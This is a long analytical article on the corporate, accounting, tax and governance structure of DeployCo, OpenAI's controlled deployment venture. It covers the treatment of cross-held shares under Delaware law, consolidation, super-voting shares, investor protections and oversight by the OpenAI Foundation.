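OpenAI reportedly valued itself at $300 billion when it bought Statsig. Less than six months later, investors agreed to a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. Even allowing for new shares issued in the meantime, each share that Statsig's owners received had probably at least doubled in value. This may make future sellers more willing to accept shares, although OpenAI would have to be worth about $2.5 trillion to double again from its November valuation.

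DeployCo's holding of OpenAI shares is small compared with the price of OpenAI's larger acquisitions. The initial $500 million would have paid for Neptune.ai, less than half of Statsig, or about a tenth of the io shares that OpenAI did not already own. Even with the optional $1 billion, DeployCo could not have afforded io. The shares are better suited to buying several consultancies or small software firms.

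Because DeployCo already holds OpenAI shares, the partners don't have to negotiate with each other over each purchase of that size. If OpenAI instead bought a consultancy with its own new shares and wanted to place it in DeployCo, it would expect cash or more DeployCo shares in return. The outside investors would want to know that the price was fair, since OpenAI would be on both sides of the transaction. When OpenAI contributes shares at the start, the partners agree on the shares' value once. DeployCo can then negotiate directly with sellers, without asking OpenAI to issue shares for each purchase.

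The holding also lets DeployCo offer sellers OpenAI shares, which are more attractive than its own. A seller who accepted ordinary DeployCo shares would rank behind the outside investors and own part of a business that is only months old. OpenAI has a longer record of funding rounds and a prospective stock market listing. Its shares may also help DeployCo keep staff after a purchase, because the engineers it acquires will work beside people on loan from OpenAI, many of whom probably own OpenAI shares.

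Buying consultancies with OpenAI shares leaves DeployCo more cash for its payroll. Saving cash matters more to DeployCo than to OpenAI, because $500 million is an eighth of the roughly $4 billion DeployCo started with. The Next Web cited unnamed analysts who expected DeployCo to have 2,000 to 4,000 engineers within three years. At an assumed $300,000 each, 4,000 engineers would cost $1.2 billion a year.

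## How law, accounting and tax treat OpenAI shares held by DeployCo

OpenAI controls DeployCo, and DeployCo owns a small part of OpenAI until it spends its OpenAI shares. Without special rules, a company in OpenAI's position could vote its own shares or count the same assets twice. The rules that prevent this are public, but how some of them apply to DeployCo depends on unpublished contracts.

Delaware law does not forbid OpenAI and DeployCo from holding each other's shares. Under section 152 of the Delaware Code, a corporation's board can issue shares for cash, property or "any benefit to the corporation". Unless there is actual fraud, the directors' judgment of the value of what the corporation receives is conclusive. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, so its board can accept DeployCo shares as payment for OpenAI shares. A shareholder who merely thought the board had overvalued DeployCo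 would have little chance of undoing the exchange.

### Why DeployCo can't vote its OpenAI shares

Section 160(c) of the same statute removes the vote from shares that belong to the corporation that issued them or to a company it controls. These shares also don't count towards a quorum, the minimum number of votes that must be present for a valid meeting. DeployCo keeps the other rights of an owner, including the right to sell the shares and receive any dividends.

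The rule exists to stop directors from using the company's own shares to keep themselves in office. A New York court objected to the practice as early as 1826, according to the history in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Speiser v. Baker* (1987). Directors at first held the shares through trusts and agents. Once states let corporations own stock in each other, at the end of the nineteenth century, directors could use subsidiaries instead. In *Italo Petroleum* (1934), the Delaware court refused to count votes cast by a subsidiary that was 99% owned by its parent. The parent argued that the subsidiary was a separate legal person, but the court thought this took the idea of separate companies to "an unreasonable extreme".

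*Speiser* was harder because the parent had few votes in its subsidiary. Marvin Speiser and Leon Baker controlled a listed company, Health-Chem, with less than 35% of its equity between them. Another company, Health Med, held 42% of Health-Chem's shares. Health-Chem owned 95% of Health Med's equity, but as preferred stock with only about 9% of the votes. The two men held the remaining votes, so they could use Health Med's block to outvote Health-Chem's public shareholders, whose money had mostly paid for it. After they fell out, Baker asked the court to declare that Health Med could not vote the block.

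At the time, the statute barred a subsidiary from voting its parent's shares if the parent held most of the subsidiary's votes. Chancellor William Allen agreed with Speiser that 9% was not a majority. But he held that shares held by a subsidiary could still "belong to" the parent in a case like this one, and he refused to dismiss Baker's claim. At that early stage, the court had to assume that Baker's allegations were true. Allen also let the claim proceed on the separate ground that Speiser might have breached his duty of loyalty to Health-Chem's shareholders.

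Neither case involved an LLC, and the statute mentioned only "another corporation", so a court would have had to rely on the broad reading in *Speiser* for shares held through an LLC. The Delaware General Assembly's *SB 113* (2021) settled the point by extending section 160(c), from 1 August 2021, to "any other entity" if the corporation holds most of the voting power in it or controls it in some other way. The official summary gives the right to appoint the entity's governing body as an example of control. The law firm Morris Nichols' *2021 Amendments to the DGCL and Delaware’s Alternative Entity Statutes* describes the change as a clarification.

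The rule almost certainly applies to DeployCo, since OpenAI has said publicly that it majority-owns and controls the company. It doesn't matter whether OpenAI's control comes from super-voting shares, ordinary votes or a right to appoint the managers. If the Financial Times was wrong about the legal form and DeployCo is a corporation, the older wording about majority votes would very probably lead to the same result. The rule would have an effect unless DeployCo hadn't yet received the shares or had received non-voting shares.

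The partners probably can't avoid the rule by letting the outside investors decide how DeployCo votes. The statute removes the vote because of who owns the shares, and DeployCo would still own them. The statute exempts shares that a corporation holds in a fiduciary capacity, for example as a trustee, but DeployCo reportedly holds these for its own use.

The rule affects very few votes. The first $500 million bought about 0.059% of OpenAI, compared with Health Med's 42% of Health-Chem, and the OpenAI Foundation has the right to appoint OpenAI's directors anyway. The rule does delay a small dilution of existing owners' voting power. If OpenAI issued new shares with one vote each, an owner with 27% before the contribution would hold about 26.98% of the shares afterwards but still 27% of the usable votes. When DeployCo uses the shares to buy a company, the sellers can vote them, and the owner's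 voting percentage falls too.

### How the shares appear in OpenAI's accounts

The US accounting standard ASC 810 requires a parent to combine its accounts with those of the companies it controls, and it contains two tests of control. For most companies, the owner with more than half of the votes must consolidate. The other test is for "variable interest entities", companies where votes are a poor guide to who bears the risk. DeployCo might be one, because a guaranteed return would protect its outside investors from losses that owners normally bear. In that case, the company that both directs DeployCo's most important activities and has significant exposure to its gains or losses must consolidate it.

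OpenAI probably has to consolidate DeployCo under either test. This could change mainly if the outside investors can veto ordinary business decisions, such as the annual budget or the choice of managers, because OpenAI might then lack control for accounting purposes even with most of the votes. Nobody has reported such vetoes, and they would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of DeployCo as a company it controls.

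If OpenAI consolidates DeployCo, ASC 810 requires the group to treat DeployCo's OpenAI shares as if OpenAI had bought them back, so they are neither an asset nor part of the shares outstanding. Health-Chem's accountants had treated Health Med's block of shares this way, and the Delaware Court of Chancery took that as good evidence that the shares really belonged to Health-Chem.

On its own books, OpenAI would show a $500 million stake in DeployCo, and DeployCo would show $500 million of OpenAI shares. Consolidation removes both entries because a group can't become richer by holding claims on itself.

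The table shows the group's balance sheet through the contribution and then the hypothetical purchase described earlier, in which DeployCo pays $50 million in cash and $150 million in OpenAI shares for an engineering firm. It starts with the outside investors' $4 billion and omits OpenAI's other assets and liabilities.

| $ million | Before the contribution | After the contribution | After the purchase |
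|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,950 |
| OpenAI shares held by DeployCo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Engineering firm | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Total assets | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,150 |
| Claims of all owners, including the outside investors | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,150 |

The contribution doesn't change the group's totals. The owners' claims rise by $150 million only when the sellers accept the shares, because the group then gains a firm and outsiders hold the shares. The result is the same as if OpenAI had issued new shares to the sellers that day. But on DeployCo's separate balance sheet, assets would rise from $4 billion to $4.5 billion at the contribution and stay there after the purchase, because DeployCo exchanges cash and shares for a firm of equal value.

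The group would also record no profit from the rise in OpenAI's share price, an estimated gain of $230 million by November, even if DeployCo used the whole block at the higher price. A company that reissues its own shares for more than they cost records the difference directly in equity.

Accountants would normally treat shares that founders keep only if they stay as pay for the founders' future work. In the hypothetical purchase, the group would record $60 million of such shares as an expense over the three years, and only the other $140 million would count as the price of the firm.

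### Whether DeployCo takes costs off OpenAI's books

Vinn and Hu reported that the venture could absorb the upfront cost of deploying engineers and so ease the pressure on OpenAI before a listing. But if OpenAI consolidates DeployCo, those costs would still appear in OpenAI's reported results. OpenAI would have to report all of DeployCo's revenue and costs, even though outsiders own part of the company. The group's costs would also include the salaries of engineers OpenAI lends to DeployCo, whichever company paid them.

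Outside ownership of subsidiaries changes a line near the bottom of the income statement, where accountants divide the group's total profit or loss between the parent's shareholders and the subsidiaries' outside owners. Those owners' stakes are called noncontrolling interests.

OpenAI's accounts already divided losses this way before DeployCo existed. According to figures from the audited 2025 accounts, published in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, OpenAI had a net loss of $60.35 billion. It assigned $21.82 billion of that to two kinds of noncontrolling interest, leaving $38.53 billion for the company itself. This is the usual division of a loss among owners, and it did not reduce the operating loss of $20.92 billion. Zitron, however, described it as removing costs, and found the equivalent line for 2024 unclear.

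How DeployCo's losses are divided depends on the contract. Suppose DeployCo bills clients $400 million and spends $900 million in one year. OpenAI's operating loss grows by $500 million in every case below, but the loss left for OpenAI's shareholders varies widely.

| How the owners share DeployCo's results | Outside investors' part | Loss left for OpenAI's shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion, with a 29% outside stake | Loss of $145 million | $355 million |
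| OpenAI's stake absorbs losses first | Nothing | $500 million |
| OpenAI's stake absorbs losses first, and the group owes the full promised return | Gain of $700 million | $1.2 billion |

The $700 million is one year's return at 17.5% on $4 billion. The first case makes OpenAI's results look best but fits the reported terms worst, because investors who rank ahead of the ordinary owners would not normally share losses equally with them. In the last case, OpenAI's shareholders would bear a larger reported loss than if OpenAI had run the same business with its own money. Whether the full return counts each year depends on whether the group has to pay it even when DeployCo doesn't have enough money of its own.

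The sources' claim is much more accurate in cash terms. The outside investors' $4 billion can pay for engineers without using OpenAI's money, and it would last eight years if DeployCo lost $500 million a year and bought no companies. OpenAI's consolidated cash flow statement would still include the spending, but it would also show the outside investment that covers it.

DeployCo's costs are small for OpenAI in any case. Even with 4,000 engineers, at the $1.2 billion a year estimated earlier, DeployCo would add about 3.5% to the $34 billion that OpenAI spent in 2025. OpenAI's draft prospectus also can't have contained much of DeployCo's spending, because OpenAI announced the draft on 8 June, according to CBS News, only four weeks after DeployCo's launch. A listing in 2027 would require newer accounts, which would include that spending.

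OpenAI could keep the costs out of its operating results by giving up control of DeployCo. It would then probably use the equity method, under which an investor reports its share of another company's profit or loss on a single line. That would be a large sacrifice for better-looking accounts, and OpenAI evidently chose to keep control.

Vinn and Hu's sources also mentioned clearer segment reporting. A segment is a part of a business whose results top managers review separately, and public companies must publish revenue and profit figures for larger segments. OpenAI calls DeployCo "a standalone business unit", which suggests that OpenAI's managers receive separate figures for it. If OpenAI reported DeployCo as a segment, prospective shareholders could see how much of its revenue comes from consulting, which needs many more staff than selling access to software.

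OpenAI could get this benefit without a joint venture, since an internal division can also be a segment. The rules also might not require OpenAI to report DeployCo separately. They require separate reporting once a segment reaches 10% of the company's revenue, profit or loss, or assets, and 10% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $1.3 billion. If DeployCo fell below all of these thresholds, OpenAI could still choose to publish its figures.

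### How OpenAI might classify the outside investors' stake

Under US accounting rules, mainly a standard called ASC 480, where a stake goes on the balance sheet depends on what the company has to pay and who can force it to pay, not on whether the stake is called "preferred equity." There are three likely outcomes for DeployCo.

| What the contract requires | Where the stake appears | How the promised return appears |
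|---|---|---|
| DeployCo must buy back the stakes on a fixed date | Liabilities | Interest expense, which increases the group's net loss |
| The investors can demand repayment, or an event outside OpenAI's control can trigger it | Between liabilities and equity, as "temporary equity" | Usually a deduction from the results left for OpenAI's shareholders |
| Nobody can force DeployCo to buy back the stakes | Equity, as a noncontrolling interest | A larger part of any profit for the outside investors |

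Temporary equity is a category that the Securities and Exchange Commission requires in the accounts of companies that file with it. OpenAI's 2025 accounts already had something similar. According to Zitron, $3.95 billion of the losses that OpenAI assigned to outsiders went to "redeemable" noncontrolling interests, whose holders may be able to get their money back.

The reported terms don't settle which outcome applies to DeployCo. Axios called the minimum return guaranteed and Vinn and Hu's sources mentioned "downside protection", and both suggest that somebody has to pay. If the investors can demand repayment after their five-year commitment, the stake is most likely temporary equity. If DeployCo must repay them then whether or not they ask, the stake is a liability. But the five years could just be the period during which they have promised not to sell.

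A separate promise by OpenAI could be a liability even if the DeployCo stake itself counts as equity. For example, OpenAI might have agreed to buy the investors out at a price that gives them their minimum return. That promise could still be a liability if OpenAI paid in its own shares. A firm obligation to deliver a variable number of shares worth a fixed dollar amount is usually a liability, because the holder is owed a sum of money and bears no risk from the share price.

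A $4 billion liability would stand out on OpenAI's balance sheet. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI had no debt at the end of March and less than $750 million of lease liabilities. Prospective shareholders might reasonably see a stake with a guaranteed return as borrowing, wherever it appeared in the accounts.

Accounting classification has recently had a large effect on OpenAI's reported results. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, its investors received convertible interests that US rules treated as liabilities, as Gizmodo noted, citing the Financial Times. Changes in the value of those interests and of a liability for warrants, which are rights to buy shares, produced a paper loss of $41.55 billion, about twice the operating loss. DeployCo could hardly have an effect that large, because the outside stake is much smaller and its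 profits are reportedly capped.

### Tax when DeployCo spends the shares

Under Section 1032 of the US tax code, a corporation normally owes no tax when it exchanges its own shares for money or property. OpenAI could therefore buy a firm with new shares without a taxable gain, but it might not keep this exemption if DeployCo makes the purchase.

US tax law treats an LLC with several owners as a partnership unless it chooses to be taxed as a corporation. Nobody has reported which treatment DeployCo chose. A partnership pays no federal income tax itself, and its owners report its gains and losses on their own returns.

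A tax problem arises when a partnership spends its corporate partner's shares. DeployCo would take over OpenAI's tax basis in the shares, which tax lawyers usually assume to be zero because a company pays nothing to create them. If DeployCo then spent shares worth $500 million, it would have a gain of $500 million. The tax code assigns any gain that existed when property was contributed to the partner who contributed it. OpenAI would therefore have a taxable gain on its own shares and, at the 21% corporate rate, owe $105 million before using any past losses.

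The Internal Revenue Service solved this problem in 1999 with Revenue Ruling 99-57. The ruling treats the corporate partner's part of the gain as if the corporation had exchanged the shares itself, so section 1032 exempts it from tax. The other partners' parts are not exempt. Suppose DeployCo spent the whole block of OpenAI shares at its estimated November value of $730 million. The first $500 million of gain would belong to OpenAI and be exempt. If the remaining $230 million were divided in proportion to ownership, OpenAI's 71% stake would give it another $163 million of exempt gain, and the outside investors' 29% would give them $67 million of taxable gain. The outside investors' preferred terms could change that split.

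The ruling very probably protects OpenAI if DeployCo is a partnership for tax purposes. If DeployCo has chosen to be taxed as a corporation, OpenAI and its partners would need a different rule. Treasury regulations can protect a subsidiary that receives its parent's shares and immediately uses them for a purchase. DeployCo reportedly holds OpenAI shares for purchases it hasn't yet agreed to, so it would have trouble meeting that condition. This is a good reason to prefer partnership treatment, and perhaps one reason OpenAI chose an LLC.

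American sellers may still do worse than if OpenAI bought their company directly. Sellers can often postpone tax on shares they receive from a corporate buyer if the deal qualifies as a tax-free reorganisation. A partnership can't be the buyer in such a deal, so they would generally owe tax on the OpenAI shares immediately, even if they couldn't sell them for a year or more. In the hypothetical $200 million purchase, sellers with almost no tax basis in their company would owe about $40 million at the top federal rate of 20% on long-term gains. After paying that from the $50 million in cash, they would have about $10 million left until they could sell their shares.

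## How super-voting shares keep decisions with OpenAI

The LLC form may save OpenAI some tax, and it also lets the partners decide almost freely who runs DeployCo. An owner of a company can have a claim on its value, votes on owners' decisions, and a right to appoint the managers. These rights usually go together in a company with one class of shares, because whoever owns most of the shares has most of the votes and can elect the managers. An LLC agreement can separate these rights. OpenAI announced that it owns a majority of DeployCo and controls it, but did not say which rights give it control.

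### How an LLC agreement can divide value, votes and management

If the owners of a Delaware LLC write no rules of their own, they manage the company themselves under section 18-402 of the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, and those entitled to more than half of its profits have the final say.

Under this default, OpenAI could have lost control of DeployCo even with a majority stake. The outside investors reportedly have first claim to a return worth $700 million a year. In any year when DeployCo earned less than $1.4 billion, they could argue that they were entitled to more than half of the profits and therefore to control. OpenAI thus had good reason to want a contract that separates votes from profits.

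Delaware law makes such a contract easy to write. Section 18-302 of the Delaware Code lets an LLC agreement create classes of owners with different powers, count votes per person, by financial interest or on "any other basis", and leave some owners with no vote. Section 18-404 allows the same for managers. For example, if the outside investors appointed five managers with one vote each and OpenAI appointed four with two votes each, OpenAI's managers would win by eight votes to five. A court is unlikely to rewrite such an arrangement just because it looks lopsided, since section 18-1101 makes it state policy to give "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract".

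An LLC's manager can be another company. If the LLC agreement names OpenAI as sole manager and gives nobody else the power to remove it, OpenAI runs DeployCo however many votes it holds, and super-voting shares matter only for the few decisions left to the owners. The Financial Times wrote in April that Lightcap was managing DeployCo, but he may not be its manager in the legal sense.

### How many votes OpenAI might have

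Suppose OpenAI owns a fraction s of all DeployCo shares and has n votes on each, while every other share has one vote. If we count all the shares together as 1, OpenAI has ns votes and the other owners have 1 − s. OpenAI's part of the total is

ns / (ns + 1 − s).

If OpenAI holds a fraction s of the shares, with n votes per share, and every other share has one vote, OpenAI has a majority when ns > 1 − s, or s > 1/(n + 1). With one vote per share, OpenAI needs more than half of the shares. With ten, it needs more than 1/11, or about 9.1%. Nobody has published the real n, but ten is common among listed technology companies, including Alphabet and Meta.

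OpenAI's fraction of the shares is not public either. Private Equity Wire's *OpenAI launches $10bn AI deployment venture with PE partners* reported, citing Bloomberg, that the $10 billion valuation excluded the new capital. If so, and if all shares were priced equally, OpenAI could own up to 10/14 of them, or about 71%. The figure would be 72% if OpenAI's own $500 million came on top of the $10 billion, and lower if staff or anyone else also owned shares.

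| OpenAI's part of the shares | Its part of the votes at one vote per share | Its part of the votes at ten votes per share |
|---|---|---|
| 71.4% | 71.4% | 96.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 93.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 90.9% |
| 25% | 25% | 76.9% |
| 11.1% | 11.1% | 55.6% |

The 60% row applies if the $10 billion was a post-money valuation, and the 11.1% row applies if the partners divided DeployCo strictly by what they reportedly paid in. An 11.1% stake would contradict OpenAI's statement that it owns a majority, but ten votes per share would still give OpenAI control.

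### Why OpenAI might want votes it does not need yet

With 71% of the shares, OpenAI would win every ordinary vote even without super-voting stock. The extra votes make more sense if it expects its percentage to fall.

New investment is the obvious way for that to happen. If DeployCo raised more money at its $14 billion post-money valuation and OpenAI bought none of the new shares, OpenAI would drop to exactly half after another $6 billion:

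10 / (14 + 6) = 50%.

At ten votes per share, OpenAI would keep a majority of the votes until outsiders had put in $96 billion. Even the $6 billion needed to end its majority at one vote per share is a lot for a company that may need years to spend its first $4 billion, so OpenAI was hardly in danger of losing its majority soon. If OpenAI started with 60%, however, $2 billion would be enough. OpenAI could always protect its majority by refusing to let DeployCo issue shares, but without extra votes it might then have to choose between keeping control and raising money.

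DeployCo has hundreds of engineers to keep, so it may also want to pay its staff partly in shares, though nobody has reported a pool for this. Start-ups commonly set aside 10% to 20%, and a pool of 15% would reduce OpenAI's 71% to about 61%. Raising $3 billion of new money at the same valuation would then reduce it to half. But LLCs often give staff a share of future profits without any votes, which would protect OpenAI's control as well as super-voting shares would.

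Paying for acquisitions in DeployCo shares would dilute OpenAI as new investment would. DeployCo would have to make $6 billion of such purchases at the launch valuation to reduce OpenAI's stake to 50%, and for now sellers would probably prefer cash or OpenAI shares. Acquisitions would become a stronger reason for super-voting shares if DeployCo grew and its shares became easier to sell. The return floor could also dilute OpenAI if DeployCo paid the 17.5% in new shares at the launch price instead of in cash. OpenAI would then own about 53% after five years.

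Some decisions might need more than a simple majority. OpenAI's 71% would meet a two-thirds threshold but not one of 75% or 80%, while 96% of the votes would meet all three. Such thresholds would mostly come from the outside investors' demands. Investors who bargained for a 75% threshold probably wouldn't let OpenAI reach it alone with extra votes, so they would ask for a separate vote of their own class.

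OpenAI might also want to sell some of its DeployCo shares. Super-voting shares often turn into ordinary ones when their holder sells them. If OpenAI's shares work this way and carry ten votes each, it could sell most of its stake and keep a majority of the votes as long as it held more than 9.1% of all shares.

None of these reasons is urgent at DeployCo's present size, but together they make extra votes a sensible precaution. The launch was the best time to ask for them. OpenAI would probably need its partners' consent to add extra votes later, perhaps when its majority was already at risk. In spring 2026 it was offering them a guaranteed return, so it had something to trade. The Financial Times' single source may also have used "super-voting" loosely, for example to mean a right to appoint most of the managers.

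### What the outside investors might still be able to block

A majority of votes decides only the questions on which all shares vote together. Investors in private companies usually bargain for consent rights, a list of actions that the company can't take without their separate approval. Typical examples are changing the rights attached to their shares, issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs, and signing large contracts with the controlling owner. OpenAI's 96% would not count on those questions, because only the investors' own class would vote. A board seat is usually weaker protection. Its holder gets information and a chance to object, but the other managers can outvote the holder unless the LLC agreement requires the holder's consent.

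The clause on amendments may matter most, because whoever can change the LLC agreement can remove the other protections. The law firm Stradley warns that letting one group of owners amend an agreement without express limits is risky. If DeployCo's agreement had no amendment clause, section 18-302 would require every owner to approve a change, so the smallest of the 19 partners could block it. OpenAI is unlikely to have accepted that. An LLC agreement can also let the company create a new class that ranks ahead of existing investors without their approval. Existing owners have no right to buy part of a new issue to keep their percentage unless the contract gives them one.

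Section 18-305 lets owners demand details of the company's finances and the agreed value of any property each owner contributed, and they can enforce this right in the Court of Chancery. At DeployCo, that would include the value the partners agreed for the OpenAI shares and for any licence to use OpenAI's models. The manager can withhold trade secrets, and the original LLC agreement can narrow the right further. TPG and the other lead investors have presumably already seen the main figures, since they negotiated them.

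Delaware law also imposes fiduciary duties on the people and companies that control an LLC. They must act with care and must not enrich themselves at the company's expense. When a controller does business with its own company, a court will generally ask it to show that the price and the negotiations were fair. But Section 18-1101 lets an LLC agreement reduce or eliminate these duties, and nobody has reported whether DeployCo's agreement does so.

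The partners can't remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty that Delaware law reads into every contract. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Fried Frank Discusses the Obligations of LLC Directors and Managers* (2018) explains that the covenant bars a party from defeating expectations that the contract's terms clearly imply. The covenant doesn't require a party to put the other owners' interests first.

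*Miller v. HCP* shows how little protection the covenant can give. The investment firm HCP and its affiliates controlled the board of Trumpet Search, an LLC whose agreement gave different classes of owners different rights to payment. The board sold the company for $43 million without a broad auction, according to LexPlug's *Christopher Miller v. HCP & Company*. At that price, the HCP entities received a 200% return and lower-ranking owners got little or nothing. Christopher Miller, one of those owners, argued that the board breached the covenant. The Court of Chancery dismissed his claim because, as the National Law Review reported, the agreement left no gap for the covenant to fill.

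The covenant has more force when a contract gives someone a decision without describing how to make it. *Baldwin v. New Wood Resources LLC* (2022) concerned whether the company had to cover a person's legal costs. Under the LLC agreement, this depended on whether that person had acted in good faith, which the managers, among others, could decide. The Delaware Supreme Court held that whoever decided this also had to act in good faith, although the agreement did not expressly require it.

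The outside investors' position in court would therefore depend heavily on the wording of an agreement that isn't public. If it expressly lets OpenAI sell DeployCo on whatever terms it likes, they would have little to argue. But OpenAI's incentives differ from HCP's. HCP could be satisfied with a quick sale at a modest price because it was paid first. At DeployCo, the outside investors are reportedly paid first and OpenAI gets what is left, so OpenAI has more reason to hold out for a high price or not sell at all.

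### OpenAI's conflicts of interest

OpenAI controls DeployCo and also supplies the models that DeployCo's engineers install. If OpenAI charged DeployCo $100 million more a year for those models, DeployCo's annual profit would fall by $100 million. If the owners shared profits in proportion to their stakes, OpenAI would bear $71 million of that drop and come out $29 million ahead, at the outside investors' expense.

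The investors' reported terms change this result. The higher price costs them nothing if they have already reached the cap on their profits, or if DeployCo's profits are too low to bring them more than their minimum return and OpenAI has promised to make up any shortfall. But if DeployCo can't afford the minimum return and OpenAI has not promised to cover it, the investors could bear the whole $100 million. Clients may also pay OpenAI directly for the models. This leaves a milder form of the same conflict, because a client with a fixed budget then has less to spend on DeployCo's engineers.

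A client might sometimes be better off with a rival's model, but OpenAI mentioned only its own models when it described DeployCo's work. If DeployCo lost a contract because it would not install a rival's model, all its owners would lose consulting revenue, but only OpenAI would benefit from keeping a rival out.

OpenAI also competes with DeployCo for work. It still has its own forward deployed engineering team, led by Colin Jarvis, according to 赵, and it told customers that they could work with OpenAI, DeployCo or both. OpenAI keeps all the profit from its own team's projects but shares the profit from DeployCo's, so it has a reason to direct the best clients to its own team. While outside investors' money is paying DeployCo's bills, however, OpenAI also has a reason to send those clients to DeployCo.

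OpenAI and DeployCo could also want to buy the same firm. The duty of loyalty normally stops a controller from taking an opportunity that belongs to the company it controls. DeployCo would have had a weak claim to Pierre, the software firm that OpenAI agreed to buy in November, because OpenAI was already using Pierre's code in its Codex app. But if OpenAI bought a consultancy like Northslope, which Dina described as an applied-AI firm, for its in-house team, the outside investors could reasonably ask why DeployCo had not had the chance to buy it.

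The investors may have given up the right to object. LLC agreements with professional investors often waive the rule on business opportunities, and at DeployCo both sides had reason to want a waiver. A strict rule against competing would have been awkward for the private equity firms, which might want to buy the same companies as DeployCo, and for the consultancies, which already compete with it for clients. It would also have been awkward for Thrive Capital, apparently the Thrive that Advent listed as a founding partner. The Financial Times named Thrive Capital among investors that had bought companies to install AI in them or were planning to.

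The outside investors' best protection may be their commercial leverage, which doesn't depend on winning votes. DeployCo relies on them for introductions to the companies they own, and OpenAI may want to raise money from them again. If they thought OpenAI was treating DeployCo unfairly, they could send those companies elsewhere.

### Research on extra-vote shares

Economists have studied extra votes mainly at listed companies with two classes of shares, known as dual-class companies. The best-known American study, *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010), compiled a comprehensive list of such companies in the United States. In its data, which cover 1995 to 2002, about 6% of public companies had the structure, a figure that *Corporate governance and firm value at dual class firms* also cites. Insiders at these companies had on average about 60% of the votes but only 40% of the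 cash-flow rights, the claims on dividends and other payments to owners.

Because the two percentages differ at the same company, Gompers and his colleagues could estimate the effect of each separately. Companies were worth more, relative to their assets, when insiders had larger cash-flow rights, and less when insiders had more votes. The usual explanation is that insiders run a company better when more of their own money is at stake, but can run it worse without losing control when nobody can outvote them.

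Companies that adopt extra votes may differ from others in other ways, so this correlation doesn't prove that the votes reduce a company's value. The economists therefore ran a second test using characteristics that make a dual-class structure more likely but should not affect value directly, such as whether the company was named after a person. The estimates were similar in direction and size but statistically weaker.

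Later research has not settled the question. Kim and Michaely found that as dual-class companies age, they lose value relative to companies with one class of shares and become less efficient and less innovative. They judged most sunset clauses, which end the extra votes at some point, ineffective. They recommended ending the extra votes at a certain company age or letting the other shareholders vote periodically on whether to keep them. Adams and Ferreira (2026) reviewed the field in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* and found the evidence on the value of these shares inconclusive. They think researchers have focused too much on how extra votes protect founders from removal and too little on whether founders use that freedom to carry out a valuable plan.

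Based on its stake alone, OpenAI should be a better controller than the average insider in the 2010 study. It may own 71% of DeployCo, versus the insiders' 40%, so it would bear most of the losses if it ran the company badly. With ten votes per share, its voting power would be about 25 percentage points higher than its ownership, close to the study's average gap of 20 points.

But OpenAI also earns money by selling its models, so it can profit from decisions that make DeployCo less valuable. A founder whose wealth is mostly in one company has less opportunity to do that. Unlike ordinary shareholders, DeployCo's outside investors negotiated their terms directly with OpenAI, and their reported minimum and maximum returns make them less dependent on what DeployCo is worth. However, they can't sell their shares on a stock exchange if they lose confidence in OpenAI.

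The decline with age that Kim and Michaely found may matter little to investors who have committed their money for five years, if they can actually leave at the end. Nobody has reported a sunset clause for OpenAI's super-voting shares. During those five years, the quality of DeployCo's board could matter more. *Corporate governance and firm value at dual class firms* found that dual-class companies with strong boards tended to be worth more, and that shareholders' other rights made a significant difference only where the board was weakest.

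### Who controls OpenAI

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation ultimately controls OpenAI's votes in DeployCo. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the company most people call OpenAI, and can replace them at any time. This power comes from a special class of shares called Class N. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group's equity, slightly less than Microsoft, so OpenAI separates ownership from voting power far more sharply than DeployCo seems to.

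Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% and still choose the board. Bracy belongs to a coalition that is critical of the arrangement. Not For Private Gain, which has also scrutinised the restructuring, notes that the Foundation's power is limited because others can also remove directors, though only the Foundation can appoint them.

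If the Foundation still has 26% of OpenAI, and OpenAI has 71% of DeployCo, the Foundation's indirect claim on DeployCo is about 19%. Yet the Foundation appoints the board of OpenAI, which may have 96% of DeployCo's votes. If OpenAI went public, that alone would not change this, because new shareholders would not receive Class N shares.

The Foundation has little formal role in ordinary business at DeployCo. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI lists the actions that need the Foundation's written approval, including a sale of material assets of OpenAI and its subsidiaries taken as a whole. DeployCo was worth $14 billion, less than 2% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March, so OpenAI could probably sell DeployCo without that approval.

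On safety, a committee of the Foundation's board oversees how OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates" develop and deploy models, and DeployCo is almost certainly one of those affiliates. The committee can block a model's release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI's directors must also consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. If the committee blocked a model that DeployCo had promised to its clients, the outside investors could not overrule it, and OpenAI's directors could not consider those investors' losses.

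The Foundation may not use these powers independently, because nearly the same people would be on both sides of most disputes with OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review, reported in October 2026 that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on OpenAI's board. The exceptions were Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September.

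OpenAI's nonprofit board also had the formal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, but it could not make that decision last. It dismissed him on 17 November 2023, and he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had dismissed him afterwards left the board. However many votes OpenAI has, DeployCo's engineers could put similar pressure on it by threatening to resign, and DeployCo's outside investors could do the same by withholding clients.

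## What the outside investors receive in place of control

The outside investors put about $4 billion into a company where OpenAI can overrule them on most questions. In return, they mainly received a preferred stake with a reported minimum return of 17.5% a year. They also get early access to OpenAI's technology and engineers, and the largest investors may have seats on DeployCo's board. Brookfield, a Canadian investor, has publicly confirmed the main terms, including the minimum return, reports of which had come only from anonymous sources.

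### From the March offer to the signed deal

OpenAI was still offering the terms when Vinn and Hu described them in March. The Financial Times in April and Axios on launch day both reported the same 17.5%. Axios also reported a cap on profits, which nobody had mentioned in March, and noted that OpenAI's announcement included neither term.

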